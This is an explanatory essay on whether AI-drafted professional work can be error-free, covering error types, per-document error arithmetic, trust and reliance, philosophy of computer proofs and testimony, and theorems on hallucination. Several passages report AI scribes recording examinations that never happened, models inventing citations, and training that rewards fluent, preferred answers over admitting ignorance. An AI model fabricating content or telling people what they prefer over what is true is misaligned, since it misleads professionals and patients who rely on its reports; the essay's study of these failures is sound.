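# Whether AI can be trusted to produce error-free knowledge in professional work

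## What "error-free" means for machine-made knowledge

Knowledge work is work in which a person's main contribution is expertise. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers and scientists do this work, and they usually produce a document, such as a diagnosis, a brief, an audit report or a proof. The management writer Peter Drucker introduced the idea of the "knowledge worker" in 1959. Measuring such work requires a more precise definition. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the real work of 44 occupations, counts an occupation as "predominantly digital" if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The test's tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

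AI now drafts a good deal of professional work. Whether anyone can trust those drafts to be free of error depends heavily on what "error", "free" and "trust" mean.

### Three machines and how they go wrong

The textbook chapter *Computational Intelligence and Knowledge* uses "computational intelligence" for the field most people call artificial intelligence, because "artificial" can mean fake, as in an artificial pearl. Broadly, the term covers any computer system that does work people think needs intelligence, from programs of hand-written rules to today's language models. The everyday equivalent is "AI system". The chapter is old, and it lists medical diagnosis and legal argument among the things computers did badly, and arithmetic and sorting among the things they did well.

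A calculator applies a fixed procedure to its input. Unless the hardware is faulty, its errors come from mistyped input or from rounding, and an engineer can work out beforehand how large the rounding error can get. A rule-based expert system gives advice by applying if-then rules written by specialists. It fails when a rule is wrong or when no rule covers the case, and someone can usually trace the bad advice to the rule behind it. A language model has no such list of rules. Its developers train it on a huge body of text to give a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a fragment according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. No step in that loop checks the sentence against the world, and training tends to reward a plausible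 guess over "I don't know", so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Because the pick usually involves chance, the same question can also produce different answers. Developers can attach a search engine or a calculator, which helps, but the model's next sentence may still contradict what the search returned.

### Kinds of error

People call a plausible false statement from a language model a hallucination, but they often use the word for any machine error. The broader use is unhelpful to professionals, who have to look for different errors in different places.

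Fabrication is the crudest kind of error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from consultations. Two of them recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In one case, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note described the rash anyway. Fabricated citations are harder to spot. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes author lists that recombine real-sounding surnames from the right field, and plausible journals paired with titles they never published. Each part of the citation looks correct on its own, but the combination matches no publication.

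A misstatement misreports a real source, as when a brief cites an existing case for a holding the court never made. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that, in a test of a scribe that works from video, a patient's prawn allergy was recorded as "nil known". Misstatements survive checks that catch fabrications. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated checkers reliably found non-existent cases but did not reliably find misrepresented content.

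An outdated fact was once correct. If a court overrules a case, an unchanged research tool can start giving wrong answers the next day. A faulty inference draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from correct inputs, as when a valuation uses the right figures from the accounts but adds them up wrongly. Patwardhan and colleagues found that all the models they analysed sometimes miscalculated or made up data.

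AI models can also give different answers to the same question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two leading models graded how much the same clinical details mattered, their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models grading by a written rubric reached 0.662, though on a different set of items, which suggests that the low agreement was partly due to a vague question. These figures compare separate models, not repeated runs of one, but the problem for a professional is the same. When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Even answers that agree can share a mistake.

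### Why an omission leaves no trace

The remaining kind of error is omission, when the output lacks something that belongs in it. The errors above are all errors of commission, which a reader can check because the wrong material is present in the output. Williams's example of an omission is a missed controlling authority, meaning a decision that binds the court. One New York judge has called neglect of such authority a major problem with AI-generated filings.

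A checker can look up a false citation, but an omitted case leaves nothing in the text to look up. A brief that omits the controlling case reads exactly as it would if no such case existed, so the checker can detect the omission only with information from outside the brief.

Fox and colleagues measured how much this matters when the checker is a language model. They took clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing one known fact or by adding or altering one. A second model, the judge, then read the transcript and scored the notes. Across eight versions of the judge, its ability to score the flawed note below the sound one ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, where 0.5 is chance. For removed content, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Rewording the instructions or taking votes barely helped. It did help to have the judge list the facts in the transcript first and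 then look for each one in the note, which replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a closed question about each fact. Even then, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot suffice "even in principle". This seems right for legal work, where anything in the law might be missing. It's a bit strong for medicine, because a transcript limits what the note could have left out. Fox and colleagues also cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

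Calling something an omission also requires a view of what belonged in the document. A good clinical note is short, and its author leaves things out on purpose. Counts of omissions therefore depend on someone's judgement of importance, on which the two models in the grading exercise differed.

### Four meanings of "error-free"

In its strongest sense, "error-free" means that no error is possible. This is a claim about a method, so it covers every output, including those nobody has seen yet. Even a long run of correct outputs can't prove it, because a single error would disprove it, so it has to be supported by an argument about how the system works. Whole-number addition within a calculator's range comes close to meeting this standard.

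A judge reading an AI-generated brief wants a more modest assurance, that this particular brief contains no errors. Someone can establish that by checking the whole brief, including for omissions, but the check doesn't guarantee that the next brief will be error-free.

Someone buying an AI system for a hospital or law firm will more likely ask for an error rate below a stated bound. That requires a unit (per claim, per answer or per document), a population of cases, and a definition of error. Lawyers already measure software this way in large disputes, where they use it to pick the relevant documents out of a fixed collection and estimate from a labelled sample what share it found. Williams notes that courts have accepted this for over a decade. He doubts that it would work for drafting, because each brief is unique and because a single fabricated citation in a filed brief is a different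 kind of failure from missing 5% of the documents. The seriousness of a fabricated citation is a good reason to demand a very low bound. But the uniqueness of each brief doesn't rule out an error rate, since a firm that files a thousand briefs can count the bad ones if it can afford to check them.

The measured error rate can depend heavily on how error is defined. In their scribe study, Fox and colleagues had a model review suspected errors under two instructions, keeping everything else the same. The strict instruction was to reject each suspected error wherever rejecting it was defensible, and the other was lenient. The model confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of sampled notes with a confirmed failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

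Finally, the phrase can mean fewer errors than a competent professional makes. An AI system could meet this standard and still be wrong often, because professionals are often wrong too. For their omission benchmark, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as reference answers for judging a machine's output. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Over half the discrepancies in one collection were missing facts, some of which the clinicians may have left out deliberately, so the figures are a poor estimate of human error, but they do show that the human baseline contains errors.

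Comparisons with professionals also tend to measure something other than error, so an expert can prefer a document that has more mistakes. In GDPval, experts ranked unlabelled work by people and models. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest of the 2025 models and was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out on accuracy.

### From claim to document

Even a low error rate per claim can make an error-free document unlikely, because documents contain many claims. If each of *n* claims is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole document is right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a report of 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

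| Share of claims that are wrong | 10 claims, all right | 100 claims, all right | 1,000 claims, all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

For a 100-claim report to have a 99% chance of containing no errors, no more than about one claim in 10,000 can be wrong. If 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who finds and fixes nine in ten errors of every kind lowers the rate to 0.1% and raises the chance of an error-free report from 37% to 90%. Raising that chance to 99% requires catching 99 in 100 errors.

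The share of error-free reports depends heavily on whether errors occur independently. With a 1% error rate and 100 claims per report, the average is one wrong claim per report however the errors are distributed. If every report contains exactly one, no report is error-free. If all the errors fall in one report out of every hundred, making every claim in it wrong, 99% of reports are error-free. The per-claim rate alone is compatible with anything between those extremes, so anyone who needs the per-document rate has to count the documents that contain errors.

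The formula also leaves out omissions, because *n* includes only the claims that were made. Fox and colleagues cite figures from 50 doctors who annotated 12,999 sentences of model-written notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, but the omission rate had to be measured against the transcripts, where it was 3.45% of the sentences. By the formula, a 30-sentence note with that hallucination rate has a 64% chance of containing no hallucination, but its chance of being complete has to be calculated separately.

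### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Trust makes people more likely to rely on automation, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether they do. People relied on automation too much or too little before language models existed. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

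People's use of a source can be completely separate from their trust in it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking foolish, and who distrusted AI but used it constantly. One student, who thought AI was terrible at mathematics, said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that it happens.

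The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Annette Baier's view that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Nobody feels betrayed by a broken alarm clock, for example. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust involves optimism about another's goodwill, AI systems are not the kind of thing we can properly trust, because they have no goodwill. Other philosophers treat trust as simply the judgement that relying on someone carries little risk, which means one can trust a machine. Their critics reply that this erases the distinction between trust and reliance.

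A professional can leave that dispute open, because the practical question is when to act on an output. Williams observes that New York's rules also leave it open, requiring verification and barely mentioning trust, because law regulates conduct. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Measuring it requires two rates, how often people accept correct outputs and how often they catch incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting accepted advice is not enough, because the count includes people who had already reached the same answer themselves.

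Several kinds of evidence bear on when reliance is appropriate, and they answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
| --- | --- |
| Philosophical argument | Can a person be justified in relying on a source whose workings they can't inspect? |
| Theorems | Can the error rate reach zero, and under what assumptions? |
| Machine-checked proof | Does this conclusion follow from these formally stated premises? |
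| Statistical guarantees | How high could the error rate be, given a sample and some assumptions? |
| Tests of AI systems | How often does this system err on tasks with known answers? |
| Experiments with people | Do the people who review the output catch its errors? |
| Observation of systems in use | How many errors reach finished work, and how does that compare with professionals' own? |
| Reported failures | What has gone wrong in practice, and who bore the cost? |

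## Philosophical arguments about relying on a source one cannot inspect

A lawyer reads in an AI-generated memo that a contract claim expires after six years. The lawyer doesn't check, but the statement is true. Whether the lawyer knows the deadline or was only lucky depends on what knowledge requires. Philosophers have long asked this question about beliefs that come from eyesight, memory and other people's word, and since the 1970s they have also asked it about beliefs that come from computers.

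### Knowledge without certainty

Most philosophers today are fallibilists, who think a person can know something on evidence that doesn't guarantee its truth. Someone who reads a departure time on a station board usually knows when the train leaves, even though such boards are sometimes wrong. Under the opposing view, infallibilism, people know very little beyond the fact that they exist and are thinking. So anyone who insists that AI output be incapable of error is holding it to a stricter standard than a station board or a doctor has to meet under most theories of knowledge.

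Fallibilism allows a person to say "I know the claim expires after six years, but I might be wrong," which sounds close to a contradiction. David Lewis argued in 1996 that knowing something means ruling out every alternative except those one may properly ignore, and that one may ignore very few when an error would be disastrous. On his view, the lawyer might know the deadline in casual conversation but not when a client's whole case depends on it.

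A low error rate doesn't obviously amount to knowledge. Someone holding one of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose, but most people would deny that the holder knows this before the draw. Nobody can know a false claim, however good its source.

Knowing each claim in a document is different from knowing that the document has no errors. In 1965, D. C. Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every sentence of a book, and who still admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. These beliefs all seem reasonable, but they can't all be true. Similarly, a reader of a 100-claim report with a 1% error rate has good reason to believe each claim and also to expect an error somewhere.

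### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

The standard test case is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken announced a proof in 1976. It supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. It shows that this map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a fixed list, and that if it did, there would be a smaller map that also needs five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. The list has more than a thousand entries, and going through them without a computer was practically impossible.

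Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, is surveyable (a person can check it), and is formalisable (someone could write it out in a formal system).
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but it isn't surveyable, because nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
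3. Mathematicians accept those calculations because they trust the machine, and that trust rests on "a complex set of empirical factors".
4. The proof therefore relies on an experiment. The theorem is the first that mathematicians know a posteriori, meaning partly through experience, and mathematics is now open to the kind of error that experiments are.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. Most people can't follow a hard proof by a good mathematician, but that doesn't make it a different kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that using a computer adds an empirical element but denied that this was new, since long calculations by hand also depend on the person doing them correctly. *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* goes further and rejects the claim that such proofs are not knowable by reasoning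 alone (a priori). Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that they are not a priori, but added that a computer's report of finding a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

The history of the four color theorem supports Prawitz's view of trust. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that any mathematician could read, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In the 1980s, a student named Ulrich Schmidt found an error in Appel and Haken's computer proof, but they concluded that it didn't affect the result. Others have since checked the theorem with a proof assistant.

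Tymoczko's argument also depends on an ambiguous word, "survey". Secco and Pereira point out that he uses it both for understanding an argument as a whole and for checking every step. Mathematicians could understand the four-colour argument as a whole, because they knew why checking every case on the list would prove the theorem, but they couldn't check every step themselves.

Nobody can usefully explain why a language model produced a given sentence, but the output may be short enough to check. In 2023, researchers used a language model to write programs that build cap sets, which are collections of points satisfying a simple arithmetical condition. One program built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known set had 496. Mathematicians could confirm that the new set met the condition without understanding the model. A legal memo is harder to check, because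 a reader can look up its citations but can't find omissions that way.

### Accepting a machine's word

Tyler Burge's 1998 answer to Tymoczko starts with the role of memory in proofs. Anyone working through a long proof relies on remembering the earlier steps, but they don't test their memory first or add "my memory is reliable" to the premises. Burge thinks memory only keeps a step available, along with whatever supported it. In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren quotes him as saying that such a process "adds no force to a justification or entitlement".

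Burge had already made a similar argument about relying on what other people say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he argues that speech and writing are signs of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. A hearer may therefore accept what someone tells them unless there is reason for doubt. Burge calls this default permission an entitlement, and a person can have it without being able to explain it. The encyclopedia's *Epistemic Entitlement* notes that this helps account for how young children and animals can know things.

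The 1998 paper extends the permission to computer printouts. Appel and Haken understood the reasoning their program carried out and could in principle have done it themselves, though much more slowly. Users of the program may therefore accept its result without first proving that the computer is working, unless something suggests a malfunction. On this account, the four-color theorem rests on the mathematical reasoning the computer carried out. Facts about the hardware explain how people got access to that reasoning but aren't among its premises.

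Burge later gave up part of this position. He came to think he had been badly wrong to say that a belief based on another person's word could have purely a priori support, because the hearer has to perceive the words, so experience always contributes something. The same would seem to apply to a printout, which someone has to read. But he kept the default entitlement, which is the part that matters to a professional, who has no reason to care whether the knowledge counts as a priori.

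Burge's entitlement is much harder to apply to a language model. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) describes it as relying on one's own understanding of the words and the rationality of their source. Fluent text used to be good evidence of a rational source, but a language model can produce fluent text whether or not any reasoning supports it. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs don't have literal meanings, because meaning requires intentions that the models lack. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those outputs. If they are right, that knowledge must come from something other than Burge's entitlement.

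Even if they are wrong, the entitlement lasts only as long as there is no reason for doubt, and a lawyer who knows that language models invent citations has one. No one understands a trained network's procedure the way Appel and Haken understood their program's, either. Burge makes a good case for accepting the four-colour printout, but the lawyer with the memo needs positive evidence that the system is reliable.

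### Experts and speakers who answer for their word

Professionals also depend on people whose reasoning they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. He argued that if someone has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, that is enough to give them good reason to believe it. A layperson who insists on judging the expert's evidence personally will often end up with worse beliefs. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the community and not to any one person.

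Patients rely on radiologists without being able to see inside their heads, which weakens the complaint that nobody can see inside an AI system. But patients have other evidence about a radiologist, who has passed examinations, works among colleagues who can spot mistakes, and can lose a licence. An AI system faces no such penalty, though its vendor might, so the case for relying on it has to rest more heavily on its results.

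Some philosophers think a machine cannot give testimony at all. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling someone something is more than giving them evidence, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth and the hearer can hold the speaker to account if it is false. On this view, a language model is like a thermometer, which gives evidence but takes no responsibility for it. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that taking responsibility doesn't make a statement more likely to be true, since an unreliable speaker can sincerely vouch for a falsehood.

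Lackey's point seems right as far as knowledge goes, because people do learn things from thermometers. Accountability still matters because it gives speakers a motive to be careful and settles who has to put things right afterwards. Court rules require a lawyer to sign an AI-drafted brief, which gives it an accountable speaker, but the signature doesn't improve the brief unless the lawyer also checks it.

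### Reliability instead of inspection

Paul Humphreys gave the inspection problem its usual name, epistemic opacity. In 2009, he defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if, given the person's nature, they could never know all of these things. In *Grounds for trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek interpret opacity as the inability to access and check every step. Computer simulations of epidemics or the climate are opaque to humans in this way, so if justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing their results.

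Julian Newman argued that good engineering can prevent opacity, because well-designed software has a modular structure that lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide details of one part of a system from the people working on another. They accept that opacity will persist but deny that it rules out knowledge.

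Durán and Formanek's argument relies on reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. In its simplest form, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. Getting a good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely, but getting one by luck from an unreliable machine does not. The theory allows for occasional errors, and Goldman left it vague how often a process has to be right.

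Computational reliabilism requires researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods that support a simulation, whereas ordinary reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek, who proposed the computational version, list four sources of such reasons for simulations. The last column below applies them to language models.

| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a language model drafting professional work |
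| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements | No equations define a correct brief, so most of the work falls to comparison with known answers |
| Robustness analysis | Models built in different ways give the same result | Different models learn from much of the same text, so they can agree on a mistake |
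| History of use | Methods build up a record of successes and failures | Developers replace models often, and one version's record may not hold for the next |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether results are in the expected range | Specialists can judge the results, but nobody wrote the assumptions down |

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people, and the other populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the population model had 5% to 10% more of the population infected. Because the models were built so differently, their agreement is evidence about the timing, but it is much weaker evidence about anything they shared, such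 as their starting conditions.

The checks have to be reliable too, and so do the methods used to establish that. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends. This gap in their theory applies equally to a hospital relying on a blood test. The more immediate problem for a language model is that three of the four sources provide weaker support than they do for a simulation, so the case for relying on the model rests mostly on testing it against known answers.

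### The generality problem

In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that reliabilism doesn't specify which type of process should be judged for reliability. Testing raises the same question. Only a repeatable type of process can have an error rate, but the process that produces any one belief belongs to many types. When someone looks out of a window and recognises a maple, they are using eyesight, identifying a tree, and identifying a maple through glass on a sunny afternoon. These types can differ in reliability.

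Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system whether a New York appellate decision is still good law, and the system says it is. Suppose also that someone has checked 1,000 of the system's answers to similar questions, a number invented for this example.

| Description of the task | Answers checked | Wrong answers | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying whether a decision is still good law | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
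| The same, for New York appellate decisions | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The same, for New York appellate decisions under appeal at the system's last data update | 20 | 12 | 60% |

If the decision was under appeal at that update, the lawyer's answer belongs in every row. The system looks fairly reliable in the top row and worse than a coin toss in the bottom one. If the description covers only this question on this occasion, the error rate is either 0% or 100%, and "reliable" means only "right this time".

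Conee and Feldman said that a solution must choose the type on principle, give sensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and stay true to the idea behind reliabilism. They argued that no existing proposal did all three. Michael Bishop replied in 2010 that any sensible theory of knowledge faces the same problem, because it has to let people rely on track records, and every track record covers some type of task.

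Bishop's reply defends reliabilism against being singled out, but it doesn't help the lawyer choose a row. A workable rule is to use the narrowest description the lawyer can recognise before relying on the answer, provided enough cases have been checked to support a figure. A lawyer who can find out that an appeal was pending shouldn't be reassured by the 4.8% figure. Twenty answers are too few to establish that the rate is 60%, but enough to justify checking this answer.

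### Indifference to truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains how Frankfurt distinguished it from lying. A liar has to care about the truth enough to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true and mainly wants to seem knowledgeable. Hicks and his co-authors apply the term to language models because, they argue, the models produce likely text and are not designed to represent the world. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model usually perceives the facts and occasionally misperceives them, whereas the same process produces both its true and its false statements.

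"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. The claim that a model produces soft bullshit is easier to defend because it doesn't require the model to have intentions.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to training. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people favour fluency, helpfulness and tone. The paper goes too far in concluding that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in this training pushes a model towards it. Raters often notice false answers and mark them down, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a program can check the result. But the argument applies to errors that raters can't see, because an answer that looks right to them earns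 the same reward as one that is right.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that language models need not bullshit if they have appropriate guardrails, and that whether a model tends to do so depends on how it is made. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) likewise treats indifference to truth as a matter of degree. It proposes a Bullshit Index, which compares the probability a model internally assigns to a statement with whether the model asserts it. The index is high when the two are unrelated. A model with the lowest possible score could still be wrong, because its internal probabilities could be inaccurate.

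"ChatGPT is Bullshit" (Hicks et al., 2024) argues that language models produce text without concern for its truth. A reliabilist can accept most of this argument and still reject the conclusion that people can't learn from language models. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but its readings are usually right, and an earnest adviser can often be wrong through incompetence. On this view, whether people can learn from a model depends on how accurate its output is, which has to be measured for each task.

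A thermometer's maker designed it so that the reading follows the temperature, while a language model's basic training only makes its text match patterns in other text. This difference is a good reason not to assume that a model is reliable, but it doesn't show that the model is unreliable, because text written by people who know a subject contains a lot of information about it.

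## Theorems on whether the error rate can reach zero

Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems about errors in language models. Unlike a track record, a theorem can cover questions that nobody has asked yet, as long as the system and the questions fit its assumptions. Most of the argument over these theorems is about whether their assumptions fit real use.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, avoid having to define truth in the real world by setting up a "formal world". In this world, a ground truth function, *f*, pairs every possible input with exactly one correct output. They define a language model as any computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns some output. The model hallucinates if, however long it trains on correct examples of *f*, it still gets at least one input wrong.

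The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List all the models in some family, such as every program that runs within a certain kind of time limit. Each model gets a separate row for every stage of its training.
2. List all possible inputs as columns, and fill in each model's output for each input.
3. Read down the diagonal: the first model's output for the first input, the second model's output for the second input, and so on.
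4. Choose a truth function that differs from the table at every point on the diagonal.

With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on for every model in the infinite table. More training doesn't help, because the table already has a row for each later stage of training. If the correct answer to question *n* instead differs from the answers of all the first *n* models, then model *k* is wrong on question *k* and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

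The truth function is also computable, since another program can run the *n*th model on the *n*th input and change the result. A single model is a family of one, so for every computable model, there is a computable truth function on which it errs.

The proof covers every architecture and training set, but its truth function is constructed only to contradict the models. It doesn't show that tax law or radiology contains such a function. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one. That supports the claim that a model used as a general problem solver will get something wrong, but not that it will get a professional's questions wrong. They also list more natural problems, such as writing out every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. When *n* is 50, there are about a quadrillion strings, more than any existing model could print.

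They also accept that a model that never answers makes no errors, and that their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

An AI can be wrong on infinitely many possible questions and still make errors in only a negligible share of its answers. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. An AI that wrongly answered every question longer than 20 characters would be wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but on only about one in a million of the questions people ask.

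Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point. They prove that a training method exists that, given enough examples, can push the probability of error below any level above zero, whatever the truth function and mix of questions. The examples must come from the same mix of questions and always have acceptable answers. This theorem and that of Xu and colleagues can both hold for the same model.

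The method in their proof is rote memorisation. It stores every question with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. With enough examples, it will have stored almost every question that anyone asks. But the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. Just 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language. They say they offer the method only as a rebuttal.

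The reply works as a rebuttal because the diagonal argument puts no lower limit on the error rate, so it can't explain why today's models make mistakes. But the reply doesn't show that anyone can build a model with a negligible error rate from the data that exists. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over the mix of questions. The remaining errors can all fall on unusual questions, so the guarantee gives little assurance to a lawyer with an unusual case.

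### Judging answers and generating them

A more informative result, from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a lower limit on the error rate itself. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, studies base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but have not gone through the later stages of training. It shows that a base model can be expected to make errors even if its training text contains none.

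They start by dividing all plausible strings into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from *E*. The task is to say which are which. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a string as valid if it gives that string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The result links the model's score on this test to the errors it generates:

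err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the base model's output is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of strings that the model misjudges in the Is-It-Valid test.
- **|*V*|/|*E*|** is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and the total probability of those strings in the training distribution.

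The test is half valid strings and half errors, so 2·err_iiv equals the share of valid strings the model rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so a model that accepts 5% of the errors will generate them more than 5% of the time. Each rejected valid string has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output. But a calibrated model has to give rejected strings as much total probability as the training distribution does. Any probability left over after the rejected valid strings has to go to rejected errors, so the model will generate those too.

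A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the strings in the test, at least 19.5% of its answers must be errors.

Calibration is a reasonable assumption for base models. If δ isn't zero, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities of the accepted strings up or down, so training tends to shrink δ.

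### Facts that appear once

Most people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues use a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how often such unseen birthdays will come up. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. A calibrated base model will give dates for these people as often as the text would, and it will be right about once in 365 tries. It should therefore err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

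The facts that appear once are therefore a gauge of how many are missing, and the model need not get those particular facts wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some small terms from the 20%. With *N* training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where sr is the share of examples whose fact appears once. The last column below assumes perfect calibration.

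| Training examples | Share appearing once | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 20% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 19.3% |

Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, which applies only to facts without a pattern. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in their training data. The docket number of an obscure case, like an ordinary person's birthday, appears rarely, so models are more likely to get it wrong.

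### New statements and limited memory

The bound leaves open whether a model could avoid errors by being badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this helps only if the model says nothing new. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, any new statement is almost certainly false, so the error rate is close to the innovation rate on average, however much data the model has.

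The second assumption limits what this means for professional work. It fits birthdays but not arithmetic, because someone can work out a sum they have never seen. The framework also counts any statement absent from the source of the training data as a hallucination, even if it is true and the model reached it by sound inference.

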